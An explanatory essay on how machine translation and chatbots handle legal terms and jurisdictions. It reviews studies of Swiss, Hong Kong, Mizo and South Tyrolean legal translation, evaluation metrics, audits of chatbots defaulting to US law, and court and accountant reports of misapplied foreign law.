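If translation software renders "consequential loss" in a contract as *Mangelfolgeschaden*, an AI reviewer reading the translation starts from the wrong legal category, however well it knows German law. The software makes many such choices in a long contract, each by estimating which words are likely to come next. A term's legal effect influences that estimate only indirectly, through the texts the software has learned from. Most measurements of the resulting translations come from places where the same law exists in more than one language, such as Switzerland and Hong Kong. These measurements are good evidence about wording but much weaker evidence about terms that cross from one country's law into another's.

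### From a source clause to a target term

Suppose a company in Madrid wants to read a Spanish translation of a US insurance policy that covers "goods lost through larceny". Killman notes in *Machine translation and legal terminology* that translators often use *hurto* for "larceny", although the American concept is wider. In Spanish law, theft is *robo* rather than *hurto* if the thief used force, such as by breaking into a building or a vehicle. The policy covers both. If the translation uses only *hurto*, the company will think that the insurer does not pay after a break-in.

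A translation system reaches its choice in roughly four steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many systems then work on one sentence at a time, while a language model can read the whole policy if the user supplies it.
2. It converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words.
3. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in the Spanish text, given the source and the Spanish words it has already written.
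4. It writes the most probable token, or one of the most probable, and repeats the third step until the translation is complete.

If x is the source text and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the translation, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

The surrounding words usually resolve ordinary ambiguity. Killman's example is "complaint", which can mean an expression of dissatisfaction, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, or one that sets out the grounds for a federal criminal charge. A sentence about a plaintiff and a defendant points to the civil meaning. But "larceny" in the insurance policy unambiguously means both kinds of theft, so more context would not make *hurto* an adequate translation. A careful translator would write *hurto o robo*.

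Training favors frequent pairings because it raises the probability of the words that human translators chose. Suppose 80 of 100 comparable training sentences have *hurto* alone and the other 20 have *hurto o robo*. A model that learned these proportions exactly would give *hurto* a probability of 0.8. But if it always wrote the most probable option, it would write *hurto* every time, even in the sentences where *hurto o robo* was right.

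Legal systems compete in a similar way when they share a language. The probability of a target term behaves like an average:

p(term | clause) = Σ p(system | clause) · p(term | clause, system)

The sum runs over the legal systems the clause might belong to. No translation system performs this calculation explicitly, but the formula shows why translation systems tend to choose terms from the largest legal system. If most of the German legal text in the training data comes from Germany, and nothing in an Italian clause indicates where the German-speaking reader lives, the term used in Germany will usually have the highest probability. A mention of the Province of Bolzano could change that if the system's input includes it.

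Machine translation doesn't require anyone to identify the governing law. Briva-Iglesias, Cavalheiro Camargo and Dogru (2024), in *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"*, asked models to translate a contract with a prompt that named only the target language. Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025), in *SwiLTra-Bench*, trained models on examples that named the source and target languages and gave the text in each. Neither format has a place to specify the legal system. An instruction to translate into Spanish doesn't specify whether the reader is in Spain, Mexico or Argentina, and a model can produce a fluent translation without determining which.

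A current language model that receives the whole contract may well notice the governing-law clause and take it into account. The user can also state the governing law and the reader's country in the prompt, but this has not always been enough. In *Large language models for terminology work*, Heinisch used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot to research Austrian and British higher-education terms. The prompts specified the language variety and the education system, but the chatbots did not reliably keep Austrian and German terms apart and invented some terms. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

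A model's stated confidence is not a reliable warning that it has chosen the wrong term. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 English terms from the earth sciences and language technology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to report lower confidence when it had missed the right term. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 stayed confident even when they were wrong, as did DeepSeek to a lesser extent. The prompt defined the main equivalent partly by how often it occurs in term databases and specialised texts. That standard is reasonable for terms about volcanoes, which are the same in French and English, but for legal terms it could favour a common translation that misleads because the concepts differ between jurisdictions.

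### Shared representations across languages

According to Heinisch, one possible reason systems confuse Austrian and German terms is that they translate through English. Research on the internal workings of language models makes this plausible. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues examined the middle layers of Llama 2 models while they translated single words, for example from French into Chinese. These layers often gave the English word a higher probability, before the Chinese word became more likely in the last layers. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used some of the same internal features for the concepts in all three languages, and separate features for the language of the answer.

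If *mortgage* and *hypothèque* shared most of their features, a model might wrongly apply the English concept's transfer of title to French law. The experiments do not establish this, because they used everyday words whose meanings hardly differ between languages, whereas the two security rights differ in scope and legal effect. A model could also have a shared feature for "security for a debt" and other features that distinguish the French rules from the English ones. To show that sharing causes legal errors, researchers would have to change the shared features and see whether the choice of term or the legal conclusion also changes. Shared features may contribute to such errors, but the frequency of pairings in the training data can explain many of them on its own.

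### Swiss law in several languages

In a 2019 study described by Bajčić and Golenko, Wiesmann had DeepL Translator and MateCat translate six Italian legal texts into German, including a power of attorney and a court judgment. Wrong and inconsistent terms were the most common errors, and Wiesmann judged the results "still insufficient". Briva-Iglesias and colleagues later compared how GPT-4, the open model Vicuna and Google Translate translated one 537-word English contract into four languages. Google Translate generally did best on automatic metrics. But three professional translators, one of whom covered both Spanish and Catalan, rated the language models about as good as Google Translate or slightly better, especially GPT-4.

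SwiLTra-Bench is far larger, with more than 180,000 pairs of Swiss legal texts from federal laws, press releases of the Federal Supreme Court, and headnotes, which are short summaries of the court's leading decisions. All three exist in German, French and Italian, and some laws also in Romansh and English. Niklaus and colleagues matched the language versions of each law by its official articles and paragraphs. They kept each law or decision entirely in either the training or the test data, and favoured recent laws for testing.

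The researchers compared dedicated translation systems, large general models, reasoning models and small open models. Extra training on the Swiss texts improved the small models considerably. Qwen2.5-32B rose from about 70 to 83 out of 100 on GEMBA-MQM, a metric that uses GPT-4o to mark translation errors. Most of the models date from 2024, so the scores understate what current systems can do. The comparison between human and automatic ratings will stay relevant for longer.

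For that comparison, legal experts on the research team rated laws and headnotes translated by the best system of each of four types. Most of the experts were doctoral candidates, and all had at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law. Two of them scored each translation independently.

| System | Laws: experts | Laws: GEMBA-MQM | Headnotes: experts | Headnotes: GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
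| o1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with extra training | 85.7 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 75.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B, a translation system | 83.8 | 88.6 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The experts preferred Claude for both kinds of text, while GEMBA-MQM ranked o1 highest. On laws, the metric gave Claude and MADLAD-400-7B almost the same score, although the experts rated them nearly 11 points apart. The experts did not fully agree with each other either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes.

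Because of the scoring rules, even the expert scores are a limited measure of legal effect. On the 100-point scale, an expert deducted 20 points for the wrong translation of a relevant legal term and 40 for a critical error, such as a reference to the wrong law. In one example in the guidelines, a translation received 60 because it replaced LBI, the French abbreviation for the Swiss patent act, with the abbreviation of a law on stock exchanges. An error that recurs in the same term counts only once, so a translation that gets a single legal term wrong would still receive 80, even if the mistake changes who has to pay. Claude's average of 94.6 for laws could mean that about one passage in four had a wrong legal term and no other errors, or that there were many trivial errors and hardly any wrong terms.

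The team built SwiLTra-Judge to extend the ratings to more texts. It gives a language model the source, the official translation, the machine translation and the experts' deduction rules. The best version averages the scores of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with those of the experts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. XCOMET, a neural metric, reached 0.48, GEMBA-MQM 0.29 and METEOR, which relies mainly on matching words, 0.16. These figures exclude the most disputed translations, the 8% on which two experts differed by at least 30 points.

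The deduction rules seem to have helped. Judges that used them had an average correlation of 0.42 with the experts, against about 0.33 for judges that gave only an overall score. Still, a correlation of 0.53 is more useful for comparing systems over thousands of passages than for approving a particular clause. Even those comparisons are uncertain. Across the whole benchmark, SwiLTra-Judge ranked MADLAD-400-7B first for laws by a small margin, but the experts had ranked it last of the four systems on their sample.

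### Hong Kong judgments and an official glossary

Hong Kong kept its common law system after the handover to China in 1997, and its official languages are English and Chinese. In *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2026) collected 344 judgments of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal from 1997 to 2022, with professional translations, and divided them into 11,099 sentence pairs. They tested how well 13 models translate such judgments from English into traditional Chinese.

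TransLaw, a system for translating court judgments, divides the work among seven agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One agent splits the judgment into sentences and coordinates the others. A second picks out the legal terms and looks them up in the glossaries of Hong Kong's Department of Justice. It must also recognise when a word has a special legal meaning. In contract law, for example, "consideration" is what a party gives in return for a promise. A third agent writes the translation and must use the glossary's terms exactly. The other four check the meaning, terms, citations and style, and if they find a problem, the sentence goes back for revision. In the tests, two or three rounds were enough.

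With this arrangement, GPT-4o scored 85.1 on a version of XCOMET, compared with 69.4 when it translated alone. The other models improved by similar amounts. Xuan and Kit also tested the systems built on three smaller models with one component removed at a time. Removing the glossary lowered the scores by 4.6 to 4.8 points. Removing the agent that checks terms lowered them by about 2.4 points, and removing the one that polishes style lowered them by less than 1.

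The loss from removing the glossary fits the frequency explanation. A model may have learned several Chinese terms for an English concept without giving Hong Kong's official one the highest probability, and the glossary overrides that ranking. Xuan and Kit conclude that what a model has learned cannot replace an authoritative glossary. This is convincing for the models they tested, which were older or fairly small. Newer models may depend less on the glossary.

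Legal training did not make up for the lack of local knowledge. The two versions of ChatLaw, a Chinese legal model, came 11th and last. Xuan and Kit suspect that the general models it was built on were weak. ChatLaw was also designed mainly for mainland Chinese law, so it may have used mainland terms instead of Hong Kong ones, but the experiment could not separate the two causes.

Ten certified legal translators rated three translations of one judgment without being told which was which. One was by GPT-4o alone, one was by TransLaw with GPT-4o, and one was the official translation. Accuracy made up 60% of the overall score, coherence 30% and style 10%. TransLaw was rated highest for accuracy and overall, while the official translation was rated higher than TransLaw for coherence and style. This is a strong result for TransLaw, but a single criminal appeal about national security is a narrow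 basis for conclusions about contracts.

### One law in two languages

A translation benchmark drawn from one legal system tests the choice of wording more than the ability to match concepts between legal systems. The German, French and Italian versions of a Swiss federal law are equally authoritative and state the same rules, so their terms are fully equivalent. In Hong Kong, lawyers gave Chinese terms the meanings of existing common law concepts. In both places, translation software that finds the official term has also found the right concept, even without information about when the rule applies or what its consequences are.

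Such a benchmark can detect some interference from other countries. In Swiss law, the usual German name for an agreed penalty is *Konventionalstrafe*. If a model translated the French *peine conventionnelle* as *Vertragsstrafe*, the term in the German Civil Code, an expert could deduct 10 points for using an unusual but correct term. Swiss readers would probably still understand it and apply Swiss law.

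The greater danger is to readers outside Switzerland, and the benchmark does not test how they would understand a translation. Suppose a German merchant has agreed to a high penalty in a contract under Swiss law. His lawyer in Munich reads *Konventionalstrafe* in the translation, recognises it as a contractual penalty and remembers that German courts generally cannot reduce one that a merchant has promised. But article 163 of the Swiss Code of Obligations requires the court to reduce an excessive penalty, even if a merchant promised it. The merchant might therefore pay too much because of a translation that would receive full marks.

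The English versions of Swiss laws come closest to testing whether legal meaning carries over to another jurisdiction, since many of their readers have learned another country's law. All the systems scored lower when translating from English than from German, French or Italian. Niklaus and colleagues point out that the English texts have no legal force and are sometimes less precise, which may have affected the scores. Even for English, they compared the translations with official wording and did not ask lawyers trained elsewhere, such as in London, what they would conclude from the English text.

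### Indian judgments in Mizo

Choosing a term is harder when the target language has no established legal vocabulary. Mizo has about 830,000 speakers, most of them in the Indian state of Mizoram, where the higher courts issue judgments in English. For *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026), Singh, Boyshana and colleagues assembled 13,168 sentence pairs from Indian judgments and professional Mizo translations.

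The human translators borrowed selectively from English. They nearly always kept "court" and kept "section" in 98% of cases, but they kept "accused" in only 8.5% and "conviction" in 5%. Names of institutions and laws mostly stayed in English, while words for a person's status or the outcome of a case were usually translated into Mizo. The researchers suggest that translators kept the English term where a substitute could leave the reader unsure which court or law was meant.

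They then trained a version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, on 11,522 of the pairs. Its score on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, rose from 20.3 to 27.5 out of 100. The test set included 230 segments chosen for their legal terms. The model matched the reference's choice of term in 150 of them. Its other results were:

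- In 50 segments, it kept an English term that the human translator had put into Mizo.
- In 19, it used a Mizo word where the translator had kept the English one.
- In 7, it used an acceptable alternative.
- In 5, it chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning.
- In 4, it left the segment in English, and in 2 it omitted something.

These figures add up to more than 230, so some segments must belong to more than one group. In one of the five cases where the meaning changed, the model translated "accused" with a Mizo word for "troublemaker", which implies that the person did something wrong, even though the English term leaves that open.

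Five segments are about 2% of the legal-term sample, but this figure cannot be taken as the error rate for ordinary judgments or for larger models. "Troublemaker" is a mistranslation rather than a concept mismatch, because it does not name a comparable status in any legal system. Still, the study is unusual in counting changes of legal meaning separately. Most disagreements with the reference were about whether to borrow a word, and an overall score would not have distinguished these from the few that could harm a defendant.

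### German terms for Italian law

South Tyrol offers a more direct test of interference between legal systems. The province's authorities publish laws and decisions in Italian and German. The German terms have to express concepts of Italian law. A commission decides which terms are official, and the public database *bistro* records them. But most of the legal German in a translation system's training data comes from Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

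In South Tyrol, the official German term for the Italian *codice civile* is *Zivilgesetzbuch*. A system trained mainly on sources from Germany might instead write *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, the name of Germany's civil code. The sentence would be fluent, but the article number after it would send the reader to an unrelated provision. Even the official term can be ambiguous, because Switzerland's civil code is also called *Zivilgesetzbuch*, so a translation for Swiss readers needs to specify that the code is Italian.

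Linguists found 368 terminology errors in translations of 26 provincial decrees, about 36,000 tokens, by the commercial engine ModernMT. Several involved public bodies whose official German names the engine had not used. Terminology errors were the second most common type in such texts, after mistranslations, and one likely cause is the influence of larger German-speaking legal systems. The total does not show how many of the terms came from German or Austrian law.

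Developers have tried to make engines use local legal terms by training them on local texts. De Camillis, Stemle and colleagues found in *The MT@BZ corpus* that an engine customised for South Tyrol scored notably better than the standard engine on three automatic metrics, and more than half of the segments needed no human revision. But the province produces relatively little text. Oliver, Álvarez and colleagues (2024) did not have enough to train an engine from scratch, so they added other Italian–German texts and gave the sentences different weights. The additional texts improve the engine's general German, but they can also bring back the foreign terms that the local data was meant to replace.

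Most of these studies predate the current generation of language models. *LexEval-ST*, a doctoral project at Eurac Research in Bolzano, aims to create a benchmark for AI-generated legal texts in South Tyrolean German. It could show whether newer models distinguish between the varieties.

### What translation metrics reward

Overlap metrics compare a machine translation with one or more human references. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and chrF counts shared sequences of letters. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. These metrics give a legal term no more weight than an article or a preposition, so one wrong term in a long sentence lowers the score only slightly. Copying from the source also raises the score. In the Mizo study, the model's BLEU score was 34.1 on segments with abbreviations, which it could mostly copy from the English, and 19.7 on segments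 with legal terms.

Learned metrics such as COMET and XCOMET are neural models trained on human ratings of translations. They can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference translation. However, the people who rated the training data were not usually judging whether a clause would have the same effect in court. Learned metrics are also less reliable in specialised fields that were missing from their training.

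A third approach, *TERMJUDGE* (2026), evaluates each term separately. It compares the translation with a glossary entry or, if there is none, with the system's own most frequent translation of the term. It accepts a match, but if the translation differs, a language model checks whether the difference is an error and, if not, whether the variation makes sense in the document. Variation makes sense, for example, when an author introduces "machine translation" and later writes "MT". The final score is the average penalty for all the terms.

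On biomedical texts, this method agreed with human ratings better than ten other metrics did. Its other tests used texts from the earth sciences and language technology. Its penalties would need adjusting for law, because using the established term for a neighbouring concept carries a penalty of 1 point, while leaving a term untranslated carries a penalty of 4. In a contract, the neighbouring concept is often the more dangerous choice, because a lawyer who finds *Konventionalstrafe* in an English text will look it up but has no reason to look up "liquidated damages".

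Even a perfect score on all three kinds of metric can be compatible with a serious misunderstanding. Take a sentence from an Italian document about a rented flat in Bolzano, together with its German translation:

- *Il conduttore non è possessore dell'appartamento.*
- *Der Mieter ist nicht Besitzer der Wohnung.*

Both sentences mean that the tenant is not the possessor of the flat. If the official translation is identical to the German sentence, the sentence scores 100 on BLEU and requires no edits under TER. Nothing would lead a learned metric to lower its score. *TERMJUDGE* would accept *Besitzer* without consulting a language model if the glossary pairs it with *possessore*.

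Under Italian law, the sentence is true of any ordinary tenant. Possession there means the kind of control an owner exercises, and a tenant merely holds the flat, as in Austria. But a buyer in Munich may conclude that the flat is empty, because in Germany a tenant who has moved in is the *Besitzer*. Adding *im Sinne des italienischen Rechts* ("within the meaning of Italian law") would make clear to her that the Italian meaning applies. It would also lower the BLEU score, because five of the twelve words would not match the reference.

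## How a chatbot decides which country's law applies

People often ask chatbots legal questions without naming a country. Suppose an English-speaking engineer in Berlin, who has worked for a large company for two years, asks, "Can my employer dismiss me for no reason?" In nearly every US state the answer is yes, with exceptions such as discrimination. In Germany, an employer of that size needs a legally recognised reason, and an employee normally has three weeks from receiving written notice to challenge the dismissal in court. If the chatbot answers under US law, its answer may be correct for the United States, but the engineer may miss the German deadline.

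### Clues to the jurisdiction

When a user doesn't name a jurisdiction, a model has to infer it from whatever clues it has. Some questions contain a clear one, such as a city, a currency or the name of an authority. Vocabulary and spelling are less reliable. "Redundancy" suggests Britain or Ireland, "labor" suggests the United States, and the word *Kündigung* in an English sentence suggests a German-speaking country, but not which one. The language of the question is a poor clue, because immigrants and international students often write in the language they find easiest, whatever country they live in.

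The model may also get clues from a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the company running the chatbot can place before the conversation. The prompt may include the user's approximate location or the country that the service covers. The company may also use it to ask for brief answers, which leave less room to express doubt about which country's law applies.

A model can settle the jurisdiction as it writes, without a separate step. It writes one token at a time, and once it has written "at-will employment", the American term for a job that either side can end at any time, the most probable continuation also comes from American law. A model's jurisdictional default is the country whose law it assumes when the user names none.

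### An audit in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured these defaults with 60 prompts about public rules and services. They chose the topics using legal datasets and international frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then removed local terminology and the names of countries, statutes and agencies, which left short phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher wrote each phrase in English and Chinese.

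Four of the seven models came from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions:

- **No added prompt:** the researchers gave no instructions of their own.
- **Helpful:** the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant and to answer directly and concisely.
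- **Single answer:** the system prompt told the model to answer directly and give only its "single best response".

This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator read them all, without knowing which model wrote each one, and labelled each by the jurisdiction whose rules it mainly used. The annotator used "multiple" for answers that named two or more jurisdictions without settling on one, and "generic" for answers that kept to general principles. The table combines the results for the US and Chinese models, so the percentages in each row are out of 420 answers.

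| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another jurisdiction | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Single answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
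| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When the system prompt did not require a single answer, more than 70% of the English answers covered several jurisdictions or were generic. Requiring one answer roughly tripled the share that used US law, to 74.5%, although the instruction contained no hint about any country. A company that tells its chatbot to give one short answer may therefore unintentionally make it use US law much more often.

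In Chinese, the models used Chinese law in about half of their answers without any such demand, and the overall share hardly changed when the researchers added the demand. But the share rose from 42.9% to 58.8% for the US models and fell from 61.7% to 46.1% for the Chinese models, which gave more generic answers instead.

When the models had to give a single answer in English, the Chinese models used US law in 81.1% of cases and the US models in 69.6%, so the developer's home country does not explain the defaults. Individual models also differed, with GPT-5.4 using US law in 25% of its English answers across all three conditions and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

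### The language gap

Wang and Suresh express the effect of language as a difference between two shares. The gap for China is

gap(China) = p(China | Chinese prompt) − p(China | English prompt)

where p is the share of answers that use Chinese law. With no added prompt, the Chinese models did so in 61.7% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 7.8% of their answers to English ones. The gap is 61.7 − 7.8 = 53.9 percentage points. If language made no difference, it would be close to zero.

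The gap for the United States is the share of US answers in English minus the share in Chinese. Wang and Suresh calculated both gaps for the US and Chinese models in each condition, which gave twelve figures between 15.0 and 75.6 points. To see how much these figures depended on the particular models and prompts, they recalculated them 5,000 times with random samples of both. All twelve 95% intervals were above zero, though some were wide, as one would expect with so few models. The interval for the 53.9-point gap ran from 42.2 to 66.1. The gaps were also in the same direction in each of the seven models.

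### What the labels leave open

The 74.5% figure does not measure how often chatbots mislead people. An answer that began "In the United States" received the same label as one that described American rules without naming the country, although the engineer in Berlin could at least see that the first was about American law. The labels also do not record whether the rules were correct. Wang and Suresh did not study users, so they can't say how many would notice the wrong country or act on the answer.

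The prompts were short noun phrases, but people who need help usually write a sentence or two, often with a detail that reveals their country. They can also answer a follow-up question. The experiment therefore shows what models default to when they have almost no context.

The two sets of prompts also differed in more than language. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese ones are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, and at least one uses the mainland legal term *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), a procedure with its own statute there. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of language from that of translated wording.

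Relying on one main annotator is a smaller concern. A second person independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed on 83.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78. Labelling errors at that rate could shift the percentages somewhat but would hardly create gaps of 50 points.

### Other languages and real questions

The audit covers only two languages, but *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models with 44 questions in 12 languages. The questions, such as "When does the tax year end?", have different answers in different countries, though not all are about law. In the 11 languages other than English, the models' responses included the US answer 50% of the time on average. The figure would have been 26% if the US answer had appeared only as often as it matched a local answer.

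Wang and Suresh found almost no US answers in Chinese, but they labelled only the main legal framework in each response. Mor-Lan and colleagues also counted US answers that a model listed beside the right one. The models added the American answer to the correct local one for no good reason in 17.5% of responses, and replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5%. In languages other than English, models therefore refer to US rules unnecessarily more often than they base the whole answer on them.

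Among countries that share a language, the models favoured the larger and Western ones. When asked questions in French, they mentioned France too often and Haiti and Mali too rarely. In Spanish, they over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras and Bolivia. If the same pattern holds for legal questions in German, users in Austria and Switzerland will often get answers based on German law. A developer who tested only whether the model answered in the user's language would not notice this error.

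Unlike those two studies, *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used real questions, collecting 3,077 English queries that people had put to chatbots. One user asked how to calculate VAT on a shopping list in the Philippines, while another asked "When was the first child labor law passed?" without naming a country. Defaulting to a US perspective was among the four most frequent failures in the three widely used models tested. Web search did not consistently improve the answers. Only 247 of the queries concerned legal matters, so the study is better evidence that the default occurs in ordinary use than of how often it makes legal advice worse.

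### Possible causes

Wang and Suresh's experiment can't identify what causes the defaults, and they present their explanations as hypotheses. One is that the defaults come from the training data. English phrases such as "income tax" may often appear near mentions of American agencies and statutes, and Chinese legal terms near mentions of the institutions of the People's Republic. English text also discusses many other countries, which might explain why English prompts produced so many comparisons while Chinese prompts led more directly to one country.

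Another hypothesis is that models learn to prefer American answers during the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This could happen if the example answers and human ratings used in that training come mostly from Americans. Mor-Lan and colleagues found some support for this by comparing models before and after this stage. The US bias was stronger afterwards, although the bias between countries sharing a language was weaker. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the two versions of each model had the same earlier training. However, part of the increase could arise because assistants may list more possible answers than raw models do, and the study counted any mention of the US answer.

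Hidden instructions from the provider could also steer a model towards one country's law. They can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and the two Qwen models showed the same pattern when Wang and Suresh ran them on their own machines, where no provider could add instructions. The cause matters because a provider can change a hidden instruction in minutes, whereas a tendency learned in training may return whenever an instruction correcting it is missing.

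### Judicial warnings and documented cases

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that current AI models often rely heavily on American and "historic" law, although some are claimed to distinguish this from the law of England and Wales. The April 2025 version mentioned only US law, and the October version added "historic", so it also covers outdated rules. The October version was still the latest in October 2026, according to the same body's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

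The guidance contains no measurements, so it is evidence of what worries the judiciary, not of how often chatbots make errors. It lists American spelling and references to overseas cases among the signs that a party may have used AI. Neither sign would appear if a chatbot applied an American rule in British spelling without citing a case. The guidance also notes that people without a lawyer rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them about the law. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* similarly warns people without a lawyer that some tools may use information "not relevant to Irish law".

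A probable example arose in the Irish case *Reddan v An Bord Pleanála* (2025), a challenge to a golf club's planning permission. William Fry's *AI in Litigation* reports that the applicant, who had no lawyer, accused an architect of "subordination to perjury". The High Court did not recognise the phrase as Irish law and thought it probably came from Scotland or the United States. The usual term there is *subornation* of perjury. The applicant said he had found the phrase through online research. The judge thought it had "all the hallmarks" of ChatGPT or a similar tool, but that was an inference. The court refused permission to proceed because the applicant's grounds were not substantial enough, not because of the phrase.

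In CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, Ontario accountant Darren Lewis describes a business owner who brought him a tax plan from an AI tool and showed him the prompt and response. Lewis says the advice "clearly related to U.S. tax rules", which the client had not realised. The strategy would not have worked for a Canadian resident and could have caused problems with the tax return, but Lewis caught it in time. The same article reports that incorrect AI advice has cost half of businesses money. That figure covers every kind of mistake and comes from a survey commissioned by a company that sells AI software to accountants.

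A chatbot can also choose the right country but overlook that it has more than one jurisdiction. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a September 2025 test in which the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions from a UK location. The tools often overlooked that rules can differ within the UK, particularly on legal questions. Scotland has its own courts and much of its own law, so an answer about "UK law" is often too vague for someone with a dispute in Glasgow.

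### Asking, stating the scope or comparing

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location if the answer depends on it. If it has to answer before it knows the location, it should briefly compare a few jurisdictions or say at the start which one it has assumed. They did not test these remedies on users, so the argument for each is based mostly on what the user would have to do.

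The engineer in Berlin can answer a clarifying question with one short reply. Such questions become a greater burden if the chatbot asks them about every harmless request, and newcomers may not know which detail matters. The chatbot also has to ask for the right fact, which is usually the place of work for a dismissal but the governing law for a contract. If asked for a country, a buyer in Munich whose contract is under English law might truthfully answer "Germany" and receive the German rules on standard terms. The shoe company with customers in Germany and California needs to give more than one place, because both privacy laws apply to its file.

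A chatbot can say which country's law its answer covers in one sentence, without delaying the answer. But the user still has to work out whether the answer applies to them. Lewis's client failed to do that, even though the accountant could see at once that the advice was American. "These rules do not apply to Canadian residents" would probably help such a client more than "This describes US law". The warning should come before the answer, since a reader who has already seen "yes" may stop there.

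A short comparison suits someone who is choosing where to work or doesn't yet know which law applies. Anyone else has to read several rules to find the one they need. The comparison may also leave out the user's own country, most likely if it is small, and each country included adds another chance of error. If the user has already made the country clear, the comparison only adds the kind of unnecessary American material that Mor-Lan and colleagues found.

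Laughlin advises users to specify the jurisdiction, for example England and Wales or Scotland. This advice is sensible but helps only people who already know that the difference matters. A company that serves one jurisdiction can name it in the system prompt so that users don't have to, as long as the chatbot still checks for exceptions such as a foreign governing law. Naming the jurisdiction does not guarantee that the model will apply its law correctly.

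When someone may act on the advice, it seems best for the chatbot to ask which country is involved, without delaying any urgent warning. It could ask the engineer where she works and add, in the same message, that in some countries, including Germany, she may have only a few weeks to challenge a dismissal.

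## Applying several countries' laws to the same facts

Once the engineer has replied that she works in Berlin, the chatbot can identify which country's law to apply, but it may be less accurate on German employment law than on American. If it compares several countries' laws for her, it must also assign each legal conclusion to the legal system it belongs to, which is called jurisdiction binding. Researchers have tested both accuracy on individual countries' laws and jurisdiction binding, but the scores depend heavily on how they chose the questions and interpreted the answers.

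### Error rates in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) measured how much the quality of legal information varies between cities when the prompt names the city. Following the functional method of comparative law, they posed the same practical problems for each city and checked the solutions. They chose 100 problems from Reddit posts by people seeking legal advice, with 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic combined. They shortened each post to two or three sentences and removed local clues, such as the names of courts.

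GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to answer the question, name a specific legal provision and summarise it. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. The three models together gave 300 responses for each city.

| City | Any error | Major error | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
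| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

The models date from late 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current chatbots make mistakes. But they show that a model's test results in one jurisdiction can poorly predict its results in another.

Some minor errors would hardly matter to a user. When asked how long a landlord in Los Angeles may keep a deposit, a model correctly answered 21 days but cited the wrong subsection. A major error could leave the user with nothing to rely on. When asked about a defendant in Sydney who flees before the final court date, a model cited a provision as covering arrest warrants, but that provision lets an offender challenge the information behind the loss of parole. Only 0.5% of the responses named a law that did not exist, so looking up the law's title would have caught very few of the errors.

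The overall error rates also don't show how often each model answered that no written law applied. Gemini did so in 75 of its 300 responses, while the other two models together did so only 11 times. Curran and colleagues included these responses in the total but did not count them as errors. Gemini's error rate for Sydney was therefore 63%, but of the 76 Sydney responses that named a law, 63 (83%) were wrong.

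One possible explanation is that models have seen less text about the law of smaller jurisdictions. Curran and colleagues could not inspect the training data, but the Sydney results fit this idea. The models made errors in 39% of cases when they cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, and in all 32 cases when they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. The two acts also differ in subject and structure, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Population alone can't explain the ranking of the cities, since England and Wales has more people than California. The Californian answers relied on a few large codes, which may be easier to learn than the many separate acts that apply in London.

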